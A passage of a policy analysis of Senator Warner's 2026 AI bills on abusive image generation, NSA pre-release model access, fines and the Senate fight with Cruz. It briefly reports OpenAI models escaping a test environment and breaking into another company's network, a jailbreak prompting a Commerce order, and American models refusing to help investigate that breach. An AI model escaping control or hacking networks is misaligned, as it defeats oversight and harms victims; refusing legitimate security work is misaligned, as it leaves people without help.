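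The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have NIST start developing performance benchmarks within 90 days and set up a voluntary testing program for AI companies within 180 days. Passing a test would show only that the testers failed to get the model to produce the images the bill targets, not that the model cannot produce them.

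Under the purchasing ban, federal agencies and their contractors could not buy or use an image or video model if an agency head or the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, found that it did not comply with NIST's existing guidance on abusive content. The ban would also apply if a federal court found that the model had produced child pornography or intimate images of an identifiable adult. Agencies would have 180 days to remove the model, though they could let the vendor fix it first. If an open model had no vendor able to fix it, an agency could add its own safeguards and publicly certify that they worked.

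The test for buying a system is whether it complies with NIST's guidance. That guidance is a list of suggested practices with no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Warner's office, instead describes the test as a ban on buying systems "capable of generating" such images. That would exclude nearly every powerful image model, since a determined user can usually get around the safeguards.

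The remaining provisions apply to private companies and individuals. They would ban making or offering a product designed and promoted to defeat the controls that stop a publicly released model from generating child pornography. The wording closely follows the 1998 copyright law that bans tools for breaking digital locks. People whose likeness appears in child pornography could sue and choose $50,000 in statutory damages instead of proving their losses. Courts could triple the award for a repeat violation within three years.

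The bill treats adults' images differently from one provision to the next:

| Provision | Child sexual abuse material | Intimate images of adults |
|---|---|---|
| NIST benchmarks and voluntary testing | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on federal purchase and use | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on tools that defeat safety controls | Yes | No |
| Right to sue | Yes | No |

A woman whose colleague uses an AI service to "undress" her photo would therefore have no claim under the bill, unless perhaps the photo showed her as a child. This omission is surprising because Warner put non-consensual intimate images first on his list of abuses in July 2023 and again called for more action on them in *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

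The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 already makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI fabrications "indistinguishable" from real ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share such fakes. Fox News reported that it passed the Senate unanimously in January 2026 but still needed to pass the House. The DEFIANCE Act is aimed at individuals, while Warner's bill is unusual in also targeting the developer of the AI model.

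Its success is doubtful. The bill lets people sue if they suffer harm because a developer failed to install "sufficiently robust technical controls". But it does not require developers to install any, and it awards damages only against someone who violates it, so a developer's lawyers would surely argue that their client had not violated the bill.

### Free speech, privacy and safety research

The labeling bill would compel speech, which the First Amendment limits. A label might spoil the joke for a satirist who makes a convincing fake of a senator. But courts give the government more room to make companies disclose plain facts about their products, and the bill exempts anything that a reasonable person would not take for real, which covers much satire. The bill requires both a notice that the platform displays beside a video and a mark across the picture, and the mark is harder to defend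 in court.

The GUARD Act raises a harder question because it would bar minors from AI companions altogether. Its supporters can point to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But that case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children. The bill would also keep minors from companions that do nothing more than talk with a lonely fifteen-year-old about school. The criminal provisions are easier to defend because they target specific conduct toward minors.

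In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans already work badly on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls help only children whose parents use them, which is a good reason to have some rules that apply to everyone. Congress could require companion chatbots to refuse sexual content and respond properly to talk of suicide when the user may be a minor, without excluding minors.

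Adults would also have to prove their age before confiding in a chatbot, and a leak could then connect their names to very private conversations. To reduce this risk, the bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible and encrypt it in transit, and would bar them from selling or sharing it. The committee added a ban on hiring age-checking firms based in countries such as China or Russia. But companies could keep the data for as long as they needed it to "maintain compliance", which could be a long time because they would have to re-check users periodically. It would be safer to require them to delete the document used to prove age and keep only the result.

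Labels carry a smaller privacy risk. A record of who made a video could expose a dissident or a journalist's source. The labeling bill neither requires nor forbids identifying the user in that record.

Safety researchers have the most specific complaint about the SAFE AI Act, which is that it has no exemption for good-faith testing. They find weaknesses in a model's safeguards by writing software that attacks them, and other researchers need that software to check the results. The act lets developers sue when someone subverts their controls, so a company could seek $50,000 from a researcher who found and published a flaw. The labeling bill, by contrast, lets researchers acting in good faith remove or alter labels to test them.

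Warner could reply that the ban covers only products promoted or marketed for circumvention, which most research code is not. That limit would probably protect a paper with a technical appendix, but it is less clear that it would protect a public repository whose description advertises that it breaks a particular model's filter. Many researchers already have reason to avoid the subject, because existing law on child abuse images generally makes it illegal to produce the output they are testing for. Copying the labeling bill's exemption would remove the new risk of being sued and do little to weaken the ban on commercial tools.

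## From voluntary reporting to mandatory model testing, 2026

On July 21, 2026, Warner presented "A Framework for America's AI Future", a package of bills on data centers, competition and safety, jobs, and national security. The package included the SAFE AI Act, but the Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, would impose more on the leading AI developers by requiring them to give the NSA access to their most advanced models before release. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), describes this as the first federal mandate of its kind.

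### Which models the bill would cover

Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do, whereas many proposals for regulating AI apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A system that combines several models can also qualify.

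This definition would not go out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. It would also cover a model that refuses to help design a pathogen but would help after some retraining. But it is harder to apply, because a company can calculate its computing power before training starts but can only discover a model's abilities by testing, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Read literally, the phrase "could be modified" might also cover almost any large model.

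An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would determine which abilities count. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would have to stay out of votes that would directly benefit their employers. The bill doesn't limit the board's size, so a secretary could appoint a majority of its members.

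The board would also recommend, but could not require, best practices on cybersecurity, risks from employees with access to models, and how much companies should spend on safety research.

The board would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law but would have no deadline for finishing its tests. The duty to give the NSA access would apply as soon as the bill became law, so at first each company would have to judge whether its model was covered. King & Spalding advises developers to be ready to document their reasons.

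### Access without approval

The bill would require a company to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. With the weights, testers can retrain the model and see what it does without its safeguards, which they cannot do by questioning a public chatbot. The weights are also the part a foreign spy would most want to steal. The bill calls for a secure testing environment but has no rules on how long the NSA could keep the weights.

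The bill would also revive the research test-bed that Congress left out of the 2024 law. Operators of critical infrastructure could use it to find out what a new model might do to their systems. A water company, for instance, could let the model attack a copy of its control software and then repair the flaws the attack exposed, though three weeks is a short time to do both.

The NSA could not stop a release because, as King & Spalding point out, the bill doesn't require companies to get government approval or fix the problems that testing finds. If the NSA discovered on the twentieth day that a model could shut down a hospital's backup power, the agency would offer guidance, but the company could lawfully ignore it and release the model on schedule. The bill also has no procedure for tests that take longer than 21 days or for companies that dispute the results.

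Warner's office describes the arrangement as a "mandatory secure testing environment". Only the company's part is clearly mandatory, because no provision requires the NSA to test every model it receives. Access would still be valuable, because officials who knew about a danger could warn the likely victims, press the company to wait, or use other legal powers against it.

The bill also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, according to a letter Warner signed in August. The 21-day rule would not have required OpenAI to show those models to anyone until it was preparing to release them.

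Developers would also have to list each frontier model in a public NIST registry before releasing it, though they could contest whether they had to.

### The fines

A company that failed to give the NSA access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The fine covers only the access requirement, so a company that gave access but never registered its model would not owe it. However, the bill requires the attorney general to enforce the whole section.

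The minimum penalty comes to $3 million for 30 days and $36.5 million for a year. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $36.5 million in about 32 hours, and the largest developers have higher revenue. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a testing bill that Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would set the minimum at $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year. Warner's bill has no maximum, so a court could impose a larger penalty, but a company deciding whether to comply could not be sure that it would.

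Under this wording, the daily fine stops when the company has the NSA's guidance, but the NSA has no deadline for issuing it. A company that gave access a week late could keep paying the fine because the agency was slow.

Before going to court, the attorney general would have to notify the company and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could apparently release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the notice and then avoid the fine by complying. Withdrawing a chatbot would probably hurt the company that sells it more than the fine would. Withdrawal would achieve much less with an openly published model, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

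### Sharing intelligence with AI companies

The bill keeps the voluntary incident database and the vulnerability catalog updates from Warner's 2024 proposal. It adds a pilot program of at least three years in which the NSA would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that supply the government. Those companies could not be sued for information they shared in return. This responds to the complaint Warner passed on in 2023 that AI vendors did not know how to report a suspected intrusion to the government.

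Another section would require the director of national intelligence to report on whether AI changes the government's choice between telling a vendor about a software flaw and keeping it secret for spying. Agencies make that choice together. AI systems are now finding flaws in large numbers, and a secret flaw is less useful to a spy agency if a rival's AI is likely to find it too.

### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

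The Trump administration already had a voluntary system for testing models. Executive Order 14409, issued in early June 2026, invites companies to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. But the administration soon showed that it could also act without a company's agreement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed security concern and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The concern later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its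 new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

This account comes from a letter that Warner and four other Democratic senators sent to senior officials on August 4, which his office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but they objected that companies and customers could not predict when the government would intervene and might turn to Chinese models as a result.

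They asked nine questions and gave the administration 30 days to answer. They wanted to know which laws it was relying on, how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, whether independent experts could take part in testing, and how a company could appeal.

The senators' evidence that customers would switch was suggestive at best. They noted that one Chinese lab's stock had roughly doubled after the June order, but that shows only what investors expected. Their other example was the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, which had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. That is a real drawback of overcautious safeguards, but the senators offered no proof that government pressure had caused the refusals.

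Warner's July bill would solve part of the problem by setting a fixed 21-day period before release, which is much easier to plan for than an order that takes effect immediately. But the bill would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so a company could give the NSA the full 21 days and still have to shut a model down after launch. It also lacks the appeals process that the senators wanted from the administration.

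### The vote that Cruz blocked

By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

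That day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Risk Management and Security Act, which did not yet have a bill number, by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

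| | Secure AI Act, 2024 | Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | AI Risk Management and Security Act, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Only if the vendor agreed | NSA, at least 21 days | AI Safety Board, at least 45 days |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory, within 30 days or 72 hours |
| Enforceable safety standards | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Lapsed in January 2025 | Sent to the Commerce Committee | Cruz objected |

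Warner called his request "as pared down as possible", but its requirements went well beyond those of his July bill. The reporting duty would have closed the largest gap in his earlier proposals, which made reporting voluntary. It would also have covered incidents like OpenAI's in July, if the final definition of an incident included internal testing.

Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, argued that companies heading for enormous stock market listings could not be trusted to put safety before their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also supported the bill, citing safety incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed.

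Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. He said he shared the concern about safety and was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties.

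Cruz's procedural objection was sound. Unanimous consent suits bills that nobody opposes, and passing this one that way would have created a regulator with power over a major industry without a recorded vote. Warner is unlikely to have expected it to pass, but his request forced a Republican to object publicly and give reasons.

The complaint about too much federal authority is less clearly partisan. Unlike Warner's July bill, the Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block a model. In a *Washington Post* op-ed that same day, Hawley, a Republican, also called for mandatory testing before release.

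State laws may be harder to compromise on. In March, Warner criticized the White House for threatening to override them, and noted that the Senate had rejected an earlier attempt by 99 votes to 1. A single federal standard would spare developers from following many different rules. But if Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal one, the public could end up with less protection.

While the Senate was debating, President Trump had lunch at the White House with AI executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. He and the executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists steps for doing so. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the commitment provided for strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. Trump replied "Because they're outstanding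 people" when asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

The accord was voluntary, like the 2023 White House commitments, but it stated that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Warner can quote that line back to the companies. Johnson did not promise any legislation.

### Warner's views on risk and China

Warner grew more alarmed about AI during 2026. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’ moment* (2026) reports that in April he described going from "interested" to "literally, hair on fire". He was talking mainly about lost jobs, though he also mentioned a "holy heck moment" in cybersecurity.

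In his Senate speech on July 21, which his office published in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner said he shared many Americans' concern that AI's effects on the country and its culture "could be catastrophic". Most of his security examples involved people misusing or stealing AI, such as foreign governments and criminals using it for cyberattacks. The August letter added "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves", meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. He has not gone as far as the advocacy groups, which told the Senate that advanced AI plausibly threatens humanity's existence.

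By September he was putting safety ahead of his other AI concerns. He told the Senate that if it got safety wrong, it might never get to deal with jobs, national security or legal liability for AI agents.

Warner does not want to stop AI development. In March he called a proposed moratorium on new data centers "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Trump cited the same rivalry to argue against strict rules. On September 13 he accepted that AI needed some regulation but offered no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, as PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two days later, Warner argued in a PBS News interview that the country could make AI safer without losing the race to China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S.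 can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

Warner's argument is fairly convincing for the July bill. A company could keep training its next model during the 21 days, so the wait would delay sales more than research. The 45 days in the September bill would be a greater burden, especially if every significant update counted as a new model. Enforcement against Chinese developers is a bigger weakness. A lab in China could publish a model's weights online without giving any US agency access, and the attorney general would have little means to collect a fine. American companies would bear a burden that some of their competitors avoided.

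### After the objection

Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the September bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He expected Congress not to return until after the midterm elections on November 3. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI safety in the session between the election and the new year, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. Neither of Warner's two bills appears to have advanced by early December.

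On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles for AI regulation, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her support matters because the July bill went to that committee (Policy Soup, *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*).

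Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Cruz will then lose the Commerce Committee's chair, and Cantwell is next in line. Warner is the obvious candidate to lead the Intelligence Committee again, though the Democratic leader makes that choice. The post would let him put the NSA's part of his plan into the annual intelligence bill, as he did with the AI Security Center in 2024, but it would not give him control over a Commerce Department safety board.
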